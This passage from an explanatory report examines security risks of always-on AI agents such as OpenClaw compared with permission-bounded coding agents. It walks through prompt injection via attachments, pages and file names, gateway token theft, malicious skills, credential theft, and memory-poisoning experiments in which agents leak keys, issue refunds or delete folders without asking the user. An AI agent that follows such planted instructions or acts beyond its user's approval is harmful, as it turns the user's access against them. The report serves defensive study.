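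| Send the reply | The token's scopes and the approval policy | The server refuses until the user grants permission to send, and Codex also asks about this particular message |

With OpenClaw's default settings, all six steps could run on access the user had already set up. With permission-bounded tool use, filing the invoice requires one sign-in and no further questions, while sending the reply requires a new grant and an approval. The grant allows the agent to send mail and may last for weeks, while the approval covers one message to one recipient.

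The limits also reduce what a malicious attachment could achieve, though less than the table might suggest. Suppose the attachment contains instructions to find last year's tax return and send it to the supplier. Under the default Codex sandbox, the agent can probably read the return, because the sandbox allows reading almost everywhere, but a command to upload it would fail. The agent could still put the figures in its draft reply, and the user would have to notice them there.

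Claude Code can also limit which files it reads. One setting makes its file tools refuse any path outside the working folders, and its sandbox has a separate list of places that shell commands may not read. A user who wants to protect the tax return needs both, because the setting covers only the file tools and the list covers only shell commands.

The accounts folder has the least protection because the agent has to write there. The user can reduce the potential damage by starting each session in a folder that contains only new invoices, though moving the files after every session is a small chore.

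### What the limits cost

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs its own settings and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. Permission rules are also easy to get wrong. In a Claude Code file rule, a path that begins with a single slash starts at a folder that depends on where the user saved the rule, rather than at the top of the disk as it would almost anywhere else on macOS or Linux. Claude Code also accepts a rule that names its file-writing tool and a path, but never applies it to writes; the user has to name the editing tool instead. A user who makes either mistake may think a folder is protected when it isn't.

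The most visible drawback of manual approval is interruption. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went beyond it. With manual approval, each of those 720 would have waited for a person. That is only 7.2% of actions, but an agent takes many actions in one task. If every action had the same chance of stopping, a task of 20 actions would finish without interruption about 22% of the time, and a task of 50 actions about 2% of the time. Real interruptions probably come in clusters, which would leave more tasks uninterrupted, and Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratio depends on the work and the settings.

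OpenAI also argues that this friction harms security, because frustrated users switch to full access and lose the sandbox along with the questions. To address this, OpenAI had a second model review the 720 actions. It approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. These counts show how many questions the reviewing model saves, but they don't measure whether it approves the right actions.

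The remaining drawback is that some work cannot proceed without a person. Trębacz and colleagues write that Codex's default limits often make long background sessions impossible. If the invoice arrives at 3 a.m. and a scheduled session picks it up, the agent can file it, provided the user has already granted access to the mailbox. The reply has to wait until the user wakes up. Claude Code has a mode for unattended use that refuses any action that would otherwise need the user's approval. In auto mode, an unattended run ends after three refusals in a row or twenty in total, because nobody is there to consult.

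Users can avoid many of these stops by adding a supplier's website to the permitted domains, allowing a particular command, or approving the sending scope in advance. A client may also receive a refresh token, which lets it replace an expired access token without another sign-in, though the authorization server decides whether to issue one. The Agentic AI Foundation says the July specification's guidance on refresh tokens and step-up authorization supports long-running tasks. Each of these arrangements also leaves the agent with access when it may not need it. For example, an agent that can answer suppliers at 3 a.m. must hold permission to send mail all night, even if the only new message comes from an attacker.

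## Where is an always-on agent open to attack?

An attacker can try to reach an always-on agent through the messages it receives, the pages and files it reads, the gateway's network interface, the skills its user installs, and the credentials it stores. The message channels and network interface are open to attack because the agent keeps running and listening. Pages and files, skills, and stored credentials are weak points in Claude Code and Codex too, but attacks through them usually put more at risk in an always-on agent. Most of the public evidence comes from unusually detailed research on OpenClaw's flaws.

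### The study of 470 advisories

A security advisory is a notice that describes a flaw and usually names the version that fixes it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers 470 advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by mid-February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the developers were still merging the earlier fixes, and 247 more arrived by April 15. For selected flaws, the study also compares the code before and after the fix to identify what the developers had wrongly assumed.

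The study sorts the advisories along two axes. One is which of the system's ten layers contains the flaw.

| Layer | What it covers | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connection | Logins and requests to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming messages | Chat connectors and their checks on senders | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Rules on which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
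| Tool dispatch | File, browser and command tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | The boundary of the sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Distribution and loading of add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model input | Everything the model reads in a session | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | The machine's shell, files and network | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider | The connection to the model | 2 | 0.4% |
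| Other agents | Messages between agents | 1 | 0.2% |

The other axis is the attacker's technique. The paper's introduction refers to seven techniques, but its analysis uses six stages of an attack: initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation (gaining further rights) and impact. Five come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The paper adds context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model reads so that it proposes the attacker's actions. No rule has been broken at that stage, and the harness receives what looks like an ordinary tool call.

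More than half of the advisories concern the gateway connection and incoming messages, the two layers that exist because the agent is always listening. The gateway also has the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

The low count for the model's input, eleven advisories, is much less informative because OpenClaw's early security policy put prompt injection and exposure to the public internet out of scope. It is poor evidence of how often prompt injection works. The whole corpus also counts flaws researchers found, not attacks on users.

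Suwansathit and colleagues trace the flaws to a few recurring causes. The most general is that each part of OpenClaw treated its input as coming from a trusted source. For example, the command policy was built on the assumption that software could identify a command from its text, but the shell may interpret the same text differently. That assumption led to many related flaws. Claude Code's command rules have a similar limitation.

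Another cause is that trust was checked separately in each part of the system, and nothing checked a request along its whole route. In one case, a flaw in an agent tool could leak the gateway's access token to an outsider. Another flaw let anyone with that token change the list of approved commands. No flaw in this chain was rated above high severity, but together they let an attacker get from a tool call to control of the machine.

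The study also finds that OpenClaw had no policy designed for skills. It loaded a stranger's skill into the model's input with the same authority as the operator's instructions.

### Inbound messages

If an attacker can pass as an approved contact, the agent will carry out the attacker's requests with the user's access. The code that checks senders is therefore among the most important in the system.

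The check for approved senders failed in the same way on many chat services. In a February snapshot of the corpus, 35 advisories concerned 15 services, and 13 of those advisories arose because the connector identified approved senders by a name that users can change instead of the service's permanent identifier. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the Telegram connector's tests even checked that username matching worked, so they passed despite the flaw. The developers removed the name matching and wrote a tool to replace usernames in existing Telegram settings with account numbers. According to the study, one shared identity check for all connectors would have prevented all 13 flaws.

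Another 10 of the 35 advisories concerned connectors that did not properly verify whether a request came from the chat service. The fixes made this check unconditional. The remaining 12 advisories involved leaked credentials or unsafe content that reached the agent through a legitimate connection.

Approved contacts can also put each other at risk. According to a July copy of OpenClaw's security guide, the basic setting puts everyone's direct messages in one session, but the setup program gives each sender a separate session unless the user has chosen otherwise. The guide describes this separation only as a limit on what each conversation contains.

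Agents can also send messages to one another. In OpenClaw, a message from one agent session used to appear in another as if the user had typed it, so an attacker who controlled one session could give instructions to the other. OpenClaw now records where such a message came from and labels it for the model.

The weaknesses in sender checks result from the always-on design. A coding agent that takes requests only from its own terminal has no list of remote contacts that could contain mistakes. If its user connects it to a chat service, it has the same problem.

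### Fetched pages and files

An attacker who cannot message the agent may still influence its tool calls through prompt injection. Every agent that reads outside material has this weakness, but an always-on agent may read new material many times a day when nobody is watching.

Injected text can arrive in less obvious places than the body of an email. Four OpenClaw advisories describe injection through a chat channel's description, an error log's headers, a link's name and a folder's name, all of which the developers had treated as plain information. In the invoice example, the attachment's file name could also carry an instruction.

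MITRE (2026), which maintains a catalogue of attack methods, reviewed four early OpenClaw cases. In one, the security firm HiddenLayer showed that a hostile web page could make the agent run a command and, by planting instructions that persisted into later sessions, keep it running commands from a remote server. The demonstration did not target real users, but it showed that reading one page can be enough for an attacker to take control of an agent that has a shell.

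Besides the markers around outside text and the restricted reader agent, OpenClaw recommends switching off web search, page fetching and the browser, unless they are needed, for any agent that has other tools. MITRE recommends restricting tool calls based on untrusted data and having a person approve sensitive actions. Suwansathit and colleagues propose a more thorough change: each piece of text would carry a record of its origin, which the harness would use when deciding whether to allow a tool call. OpenClaw has so far applied this idea to messages between sessions.

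### The gateway's network interface

An attacker who has the gateway's access token can control the agent without deceiving the model. This entry point also comes from the always-on design.

The best-known flaw here is CVE-2026-25253, which let an attacker steal the gateway's token when a user opened a malicious link. According to MITRE, the attacker could then turn off user confirmation, escape the sandbox and run commands directly on the machine within milliseconds of the click. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before researchers disclosed it in early February.

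A gateway that accepted only local connections was also vulnerable. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the victim's own browser made the connection, so the attacker did not need outside access to the gateway. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) also cites a finding by the firm Oasis Security that a malicious page could hijack a locally running agent during ordinary browsing, without a browser plugin or any explicit action by the user. Keeping a gateway off the internet is worthwhile, but a malicious page opened on the same machine may still reach it.

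The January release fixed other serious flaws. Techzine lists one that let an attacker run commands through the macOS app, rated 7.8 out of 10 for severity, and a sandbox escape rated 8.8. It also reports that most of the gateways visible on the internet were still running older versions, which lacked these fixes.

Several organisations have tried to count those gateways. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports growth from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week at the end of January. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gives a count for the following days from Bitsight, a security-ratings company. SecurityScorecard, another ratings company, produced the figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, which SiliconANGLE (2026) also covered on February 9. Later counts appear in Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed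 online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Gateways visible on the internet |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 |
| January 27 to February 8 | Bitsight, in Cruz | More than 30,000 |
| About February 9 | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214, at 28,663 network addresses |
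| February 12 | Researchers cited by Constantinescu | More than 135,000 |
| Late March | Reports cited by Li and colleagues | About 500,000 |
| March 31 | Censys, in CyberDesserts | 63,070 |

The last two figures are from about the same time, yet one is eight times the other, so the scans must have counted different things. The Censys figure is more reliable because each gateway responded to a check on the day of the scan. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell sharply after a peak in February, but the March figure is nearly three times Censys's own January count.

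Censys found that most visible gateways still required a token, so they were not necessarily open to strangers. The University of Hong Kong's *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* reports more than 900 with no login. SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 as open to remote code execution, meaning that an outsider could run programs on them. Reports differ on the share it considered vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine gives 63%, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%.

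There is less evidence of actual attacks. SecurityScorecard linked 549 visible gateways to earlier breach activity, but this does not show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs decoy systems to observe attackers, recorded only 52 probes for OpenClaw and other AI services between March 10 and April 13.

Reports differ on why so many gateways were visible. Techzine repeats SecurityScorecard's statement that OpenClaw listened on every network connection by default. Censys and the project's documentation describe a default of local connections only. Most likely, the default depends on the installation, since OpenClaw states that its container images listen more widely. Li and colleagues attribute the exposure to container settings, cloud hosting and users who chose to expose their gateways.

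The gateway now refuses connections if the operator has not configured a login, and the setup program generates a token even for local use. A built-in audit command warns about risky network settings, but the operator has to run it.

### Skills from strangers

A malicious skill can let its publisher direct the agent with all the access the user has granted. In a January demonstration that MITRE reviewed, a researcher published a poisoned skill on OpenClaw's registry. The registry recorded more than 4,000 downloads in an hour, partly because flaws in its interface made the skill look trustworthy.

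Real campaigns followed almost immediately. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and announced on February 1 that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. One campaign accounted for 335 of those. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, a single account had published more than 300 skills with names such as "Yahoo Finance", all containing malware. The security company Bitdefender classified about 17% of the skills it analysed in those weeks as malicious. These high shares mostly reflect a few prolific attackers in a small, new marketplace.

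Larger percentages in some reports include careless skills, which can harm users even if their authors meant no harm, as well as malicious ones. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that the company Snyk found flaws that exposed credentials in 283 of 3,984 skills. Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills, according to Wang and colleagues.

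ClawHub responded in February by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, examine every skill. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub compares each skill's digital fingerprint with VirusTotal's records and uploads unfamiliar skills for analysis by a language model. It approves skills judged benign, adds warnings to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily because a publisher can change a skill after approval. In its announcement, OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet", since harmful instructions in plain language may not match any known malware.

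Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team studied the ClawHub marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that were still available. Two stole data from Macs, and a third delivered malware while evading both of the marketplace's main scanners. The security company JFrog had disclosed the third in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. The other two used the agent to make money. One recommended financial products through links that paid its publisher, and the other pooled users' cryptocurrency in a scheme to profit from a new coin.

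OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted the skills after Unit 42 reported them. On June 1 it announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the findings later that month.

Adding scanners helps because they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares their verdicts on the marketplace's skills. One tool searches for risky patterns in code and text, while VirusTotal combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines with the reputation of web addresses, so a disagreement between them doesn't necessarily mean that one is wrong. A skill that gives biased financial advice could still pass both.

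In June the problem was add-ons that posed as official ones, which Underhill (2026) covered in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能* reports that Manifold Security found 23 of them among 1,508 listings but found no evidence of malicious code. ClawHub tightened its naming rules on June 17 and had removed all 23 by June 19, a much faster response than in the JFrog case.

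Checks on publishers have limits too, because an attacker can take over a legitimate product. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by The Hacker News, describes a case from September in which attackers gained control of the release process for an OpenClaw memory plugin and distributed versions that stole credentials. The plugin came through npm, a general registry for JavaScript software, so ClawHub's scans were not the relevant safeguard.

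Permission-bounded agents face this risk too. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers were copying AI skills and later adding code to steal credentials, and that one family of copies had been downloaded 1.7 million times. In November, ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) described fake skills for coding agents in 487 public code repositories. One was still listed on a skills site after passing three security audits. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* identifies Claude Code users among the targets.

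A sandbox can limit what a skill's commands reach, but some skills don't use the agent's tools at all. Suwansathit and colleagues examined a skill that posed as a finance tool but was designed only to persuade the user, through the agent, to install malware. Rules on tool calls do not apply to a program that the user runs. They recommend human review of published skills, digital signatures so that software can detect altered files, and labels that let the model distinguish a stranger's skill from the operator's instructions.

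### Stored credentials

Stolen credentials let an attacker use the victim's accounts from another computer. The attacker can keep this access after the user removes the agent, until someone revokes the credentials. Most of the other entry points can lead to credential theft, which is the goal of many attackers.

*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) describes control interfaces on the internet that held keys for several AI services. In a January case that MITRE reviewed, a researcher found hundreds of such interfaces, read credentials for connected applications from a settings file, and gained full control of the agent's container. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* quotes Cisco researchers who said OpenClaw had already leaked unencrypted keys.

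Coding agents also store logins, and their commands can often read keys elsewhere on the disk. An always-on agent tends to hold more logins, because it needs mail, chat, calendar and model accounts to work without its user. It must also be able to use them at any hour, so a store that requires a password each time would be impractical when the user isn't there to enter it.

Besides the credential store added in version 2.0, OpenClaw has an audit command that can tighten the permissions on its files, which helps against other users of the computer. Its sandbox also refuses requests to share several folders where programs commonly keep keys, but this helps only if the operator has turned the sandbox on.

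### Ordinary bugs or a dangerous design?

Many of these flaws have long appeared in other software, including treating a display name as proof of identity, skipping a signature check and accepting an unsafe file path. Suwansathit and colleagues note that most of the fixes to message connectors removed code or changed a default, and required no new security technology. According to GitLab's list of advisories, some attacks work only for someone who can already log in to the gateway.

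OpenClaw's circumstances also explain a good deal. Its early policy called the project "a labor of love" and said it had no budget to pay people who reported flaws. It then gained a huge audience within weeks. The project has since appointed a lead security adviser, and it publishes a threat model, which lists the attacks it expects and how it plans to deal with them.

New advisories have probably become less frequent. The study's 470 advisories came at about six a day. If the project's public list, which had 647 on August 27, is comparable to the study's count, the average after mid-April was a little over one a day. A slowdown is to be expected as a young project matures, though researchers may also have lost interest.

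The opposing argument is that attacks on an always-on agent can have worse consequences than attacks on a simpler bot. MITRE argues that the most dangerous attacks may not rest on "low-level bugs alone", because attackers can turn the agent's intended features against its user. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, treats the risk as one of privileged access, the broad rights that companies normally reserve for administrators. Accepting an impostor's message does little harm in a weather bot, which only returns a forecast, but in OpenClaw it can give the impostor a shell, a mailbox and a browser with active logins.

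Some of the flaws also came from missing safeguards rather than small coding mistakes. For example, OpenClaw originally passed sandbox settings to the container software without checking whether they weakened the isolation. The fix added 691 lines, including a new module for those checks. About a quarter of the advisories, 116 of 470, concern the command policy and the container. Fixing these flaws makes optional protections more reliable, but does little for someone who runs OpenClaw with its current defaults.

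The project's youth is a good explanation for the number of bugs, but not for the damage each could do. Better code would have prevented many of them, including the display-name flaw and the leaked token. It would not have stopped a malicious skill, which can work without a bug if the user installs it and the agent follows it. Narrower access would have limited the damage from both bugs and malicious skills.

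## What does stored memory add to the risk?

A successful prompt injection usually ends with the agent's session, because the next session starts with a fresh conversation. But if an attacker's text gets into the notes that an always-on agent saves, the agent may read it again days later without the attacker doing anything more. Researchers call this memory poisoning, which means causing an agent to store false or malicious text that influences its later work.

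*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the invoice example. On May 30 a user asks an agent to review a supplier's onboarding document, in which an attacker has planted a payment procedure valid only until June 30. The agent stores the payment details as a supplier preference but leaves out the end date. On July 13 it processes an invoice and sends the payment to an obsolete account. The July request is ordinary, so checking it for malicious text would find nothing.

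*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares memory poisoning to stored cross-site scripting, an older attack in which someone saves malicious code on a website and the code runs when another person opens the page. Palo Alto Networks treats persistent memory as a fourth factor that worsens the lethal trifecta. It warns that an attacker could split an instruction across several messages that each look harmless, but it gives no measurements of how often this works.

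### How text enters memory and returns

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which an agent comes to write to its long-term memory:

- It follows an explicit request to remember something.
- Its standing instructions tell it to save relevant information, and the model decides what is relevant.
- The conversation grows too long for the model's input, so the agent saves a summary.
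- It turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

A filter can recognise an explicit request to remember something most easily. The other routes can carry text that looks like a useful fact, such as an email stating that a supplier's bank details have changed. Such a statement is sometimes true, and a good assistant should take note of it.

A stored entry does no harm until it returns to the model's input. Xie and colleagues tested how often this happens in an agent similar to OpenClaw. Entries in files that the harness loads at the start of every session always returned, while entries that the agent had to search for returned only about half the time, mostly because the agent did not run a search. A false line in a standing-instructions file is therefore more dangerous than the same line in a searchable archive.

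### Attacks on skills, identity and knowledge

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when an attacker alters each part of OpenClaw's stored state. The paper divides this state into three kinds. Capability is what the agent can do, which depends on its skills and their scripts. Identity covers the agent's character, rules and owner's profile, stored in AGENTS.md and three similar files. Knowledge is what the agent has learned, stored in MEMORY.md.

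The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with access to local files, Gmail and the payment service Stripe. They controlled all the accounts and kept Stripe in test mode, so no real money moved. They chose 12 harmful outcomes. Six involved leaking private data, such as a passport scan, medical notes or customer records. The other six were actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunding recent payments, deleting emails or sending a false contract termination. They tested each model on 12 cases without poisoning and 76 with it, and repeated the whole set five times.

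Most attacks took place over two sessions. The researchers first introduced the altered text or skill, then sent an ordinary-sounding request in a new session. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without checking with the user. The table gives the attack success rates.

| State altered | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
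|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

Even without poisoning, the agents took the harmful action in about a quarter of cases. Poisoning raised that to roughly two thirds or three quarters.

Each kind of alteration works differently. In one knowledge attack, the agent treated a batch of refunds as routine because of a false note that the owner regularly issued them. Without the note, it asked before issuing the refunds. In an identity attack, the owner's profile listed the attacker's address as a backup location. The agent still treated the login keys as sensitive, but it sent them there because it believed the owner had approved the address. In a capability attack, a skill performed its advertised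 function while its script deleted the agent's working folder.

Depending on the model, the agents stored between 87.5% and 100% of the false knowledge and accepted between 65.4% and 96.2% of the identity changes. Storing a false fact also made Opus 4.6 more likely to act on it. The fact led to the harmful action in 80.0% of cases when it was in the memory file, but in only 40.0% when it had come up earlier in the same conversation. For GPT-5.4, the difference was less than two percentage points.

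Stronger models resisted malicious text better than malicious code. Opus 4.6 followed harmful instructions in a skill's description in 3.3% of cases, but the agent ran harmful scripts without inspecting them, so those attacks succeeded every time. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the scripts and refused to run them, which reduced their success rate to 77.1%.

These rates describe what can happen once an attacker gets such a request to the agent. The researchers sent their prompts through Telegram and did not measure how often a stranger's email would have the same effect. They also tested only one agent, with scenarios they designed by hand.

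### Why other studies find different rates

Dash and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who could place text in outside material but could not send messages as the user. OpenClaw stored the malicious text in 34.25% of cases, and the stored text influenced a later session in 17.40% of those. Combining the two rates for each type of attack gives an average of about 5% for attacks that complete both steps. The same calculation gives about 43% for Hermes Agent, which saves information more freely and loads its memory automatically. Both agents used the open model GPT-OSS-120B, so the results may differ with other models.

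The two papers also describe OpenClaw's memory differently. Wang, Tu and colleagues write that OpenClaw loads all its persistent files in every session, while Dash and colleagues write that the agent must search its memory. Given the results on searching, this difference could explain part of the gap.

Chen and colleagues found higher rates with three other models and four memory systems. Across 24 combinations of these with OpenClaw and Hermes, malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. The researchers gave the agent the malicious text as a direct instruction in some cases, and they designed the later tasks to make recall likely. The rates therefore reflect the risk from a determined attacker more than everyday risk.

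The later request also has to be relevant to the planted memory. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false memories through documents containing optimised attack text. When a later conversation concerned the same subject as a planted preference or belief, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 1.0% when the subject was unrelated. A false memory about one supplier may therefore have no visible effect until the agent handles that supplier's next invoice.

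Ordinary use can weaken the effect of a poisoned memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) inserted one malicious tool result and followed its effects through later tasks in five memory systems. In every system, the attack affected a smaller share of later tasks when the memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless history, between 0% and 5.3%. But an always-on agent performs many tasks, and in the most affected system, 45.2% of runs still included at least one later task that went wrong.

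The problem persists in newer models, although some resist it well. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models in November on a simulated office job that involved paying suppliers and sending data. Without a defence, planted items later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5, 43% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 93% with Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the difference came from what each model saved. Llama saved something from all 108 distinct malicious documents, and Haiku from only six.

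### Written safeguards and filters

Wang, Tu and colleagues tried three written defences on Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model in their study. The first supplemented the agent's memory with facts about risks, such as that refunds are irreversible. The second added safety rules to AGENTS.md. The third was a security skill with a checklist for the agent to follow before any consequential action.

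| Defence | No poisoning | Knowledge altered | Identity altered | Capability altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts about risks | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist skill | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist worked best, but only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they installed it without loading it, attacks through altered knowledge still succeeded 71.7% of the time. None of the three did much against malicious scripts, because the model can run a script without reading it. Stopping those attacks requires protection outside the model, such as a sandbox or a check that the code comes from a trusted publisher.

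Attackers can also adapt to written rules. Pulipaka and colleagues optimised a set of instructions telling models not to store memories from outside documents. With these instructions, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of the planted preferences and beliefs. That rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker had access to the defended prompt while optimising the attack text. The same instructions kept the rate at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

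Filters that scan incoming text often miss attacks that resemble ordinary information. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught only 42.50% of these, compared with 84.44% of attacks with recognisable instructions. Most proposals therefore focus on what the agent may store and what a stored entry may do.

### Recording where each memory came from

In January, Palo Alto Networks criticised OpenClaw for storing web text, user commands and output from skills in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date. Provenance tracking addresses this by recording the source of each entry. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that an attacker can earn a high trust score by sounding confident, so an entry's source is a better basis for trust than its wording. The software also has to preserve the record of the source when the agent summarises or combines entries,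 or a stranger's claim can reappear as the agent's own note.

Motwani compared two versions of this defence. In one, the model could see labels that marked entries as trusted or untrusted, but could ignore them. In the other, the software enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory could not start an action, and the user had to confirm any untrusted detail before the agent acted on it. The table shows how often planted items caused a wrong action.

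| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Showing the labels was almost enough for four of the models, but enforcement mattered for the other two. An operator who can switch models therefore has a good reason to prefer enforcement. The remaining 5% for Llama came entirely from a simulated user who approved one in ten bad requests. When that user approved half of them, the rate rose to 15.3%.

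Enforcement moderately reduced how often the agents completed requests correctly without involving the user. With no attacker present, they did so for 86% of requests, compared with 89% to 100% without the defence. Typically, the agent had to ask the user once about a legitimate detail from outside, such as a supplier's new bank account, and then remembered the answer as the user's own statement. The planted texts were simple and were not tailored to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

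Showing the labels without enforcing them sometimes led the agent to ask users more questions. In that version, the software could merge a user's statement with an untrusted entry and mark the result as untrusted. The agent then asked for information the user had already given. With Gemini, only 70% of requests went through without a question.

### Expiry, repair and rollback

An expiry date limits how long a false memory can cause harm. Motwani's software deleted untrusted entries after 20 sessions, but this also removed legitimate details that the user still needed. In the supplier example, the agent could have avoided the July error by keeping the document's end date, but that would not have prevented a wrong payment in June.

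If the user discovers a false memory, the agent can try to remove only that entry. Chen and colleagues found that agents removed or neutralised the malicious content and kept all the required good memories in 56.1% of poisoned cases. The choice of memory system changed this rate by up to 41.3 percentage points. Repair is difficult partly because false memories can spread. Yang and colleagues observed agents acting on a poisoned entry and then recording what they had done in a new entry that supported the original. A provenance record can help find these later entries, but only if it survived each rewrite.

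Restoring an earlier version of the whole memory avoids the search for copies. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) recommends saving such versions, checking each memory before storing it, and watching for changes in the agent's behaviour. The user still has to know roughly when the poisoning happened, and the agent loses everything it has learned since the restored version was saved. Restoring the memory also can't recover a payment or an email the agent has already sent.

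### Protecting files from the agent

The most direct defence is to stop the agent from changing its own files. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested this as a written instruction to show the owner any change that could affect future sessions and wait for approval. Across the four models, the instruction reduced the average rate of malicious changes from 87.0% to 5.0%. But the rate of legitimate updates, such as recording a refund policy, also fell, from 100% to about 6%.

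The researchers conclude that the models could not reliably distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. Protecting the files therefore conflicts with learning, because an agent that cannot change its files cannot learn its user's habits. The researchers' figures may overstate how much learning is lost, though. The agent was instructed not to make a change in the same message that proposed it, so some of the blocked updates may have been waiting for approval.

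A read-only file enforced by the operating system would be stronger protection than a written instruction. With OpenClaw's default access, the file would need to belong to a different account, because an agent running as the file's owner could make it writable again. *ClawMMU* (2026) proposes moving memory protection out of the agent application, much as operating systems protect the memory of ordinary programs, but its planned tests have not yet been run.

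An agent could follow different rules for different files. It could record the user's preferences freely, store outside facts with their source, and leave changes to identity files and skills to the user. For example, the agent could learn which folder the user prefers for invoices, but it would have to ask before using a new bank account from an email. This would keep much of the convenience of memory, provided the software can reliably tell the user's messages from everyone else's.

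### Memory in permission-bounded tools

Coding agents share part of this risk because they can also carry instructions and notes from one session to the next. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They placed a malicious rule in outside material, removed the material and began a new session. In cases where the agent had stored the rule, OpenClaw followed it 75.0% to 76.4% of the time and Claude Code 59.4% to 62.5%. These rates don't measure how often an average malicious page would succeed, because they exclude cases where the agent never stored the rule and because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention.

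The effects can be hard to notice. Averaged across the four combinations, the agent followed the attacker's rule in 55.7% of cases while completing the task and showing no unusual behaviour. In one example, the agent produced a complete expense summary that named the wrong company as the recipient of a payment. Permission rules would not catch this, because the user wants the agent to write the summary. They could still stop the agent from making the payment, but a person who trusted the summary might make it instead.

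The effect also lasted across sessions. In a separate test of Claude Code with GPT-5, the agent followed retained rules in 70% of cases immediately afterwards and in 60% after four unrelated sessions.

Users of coding agents have a practical advantage because they can keep their project's memory file under version control. But if someone approves a malicious line and shares it with the project, every colleague's agent may load it too.

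## Where does permission-bounded tool use still fail?

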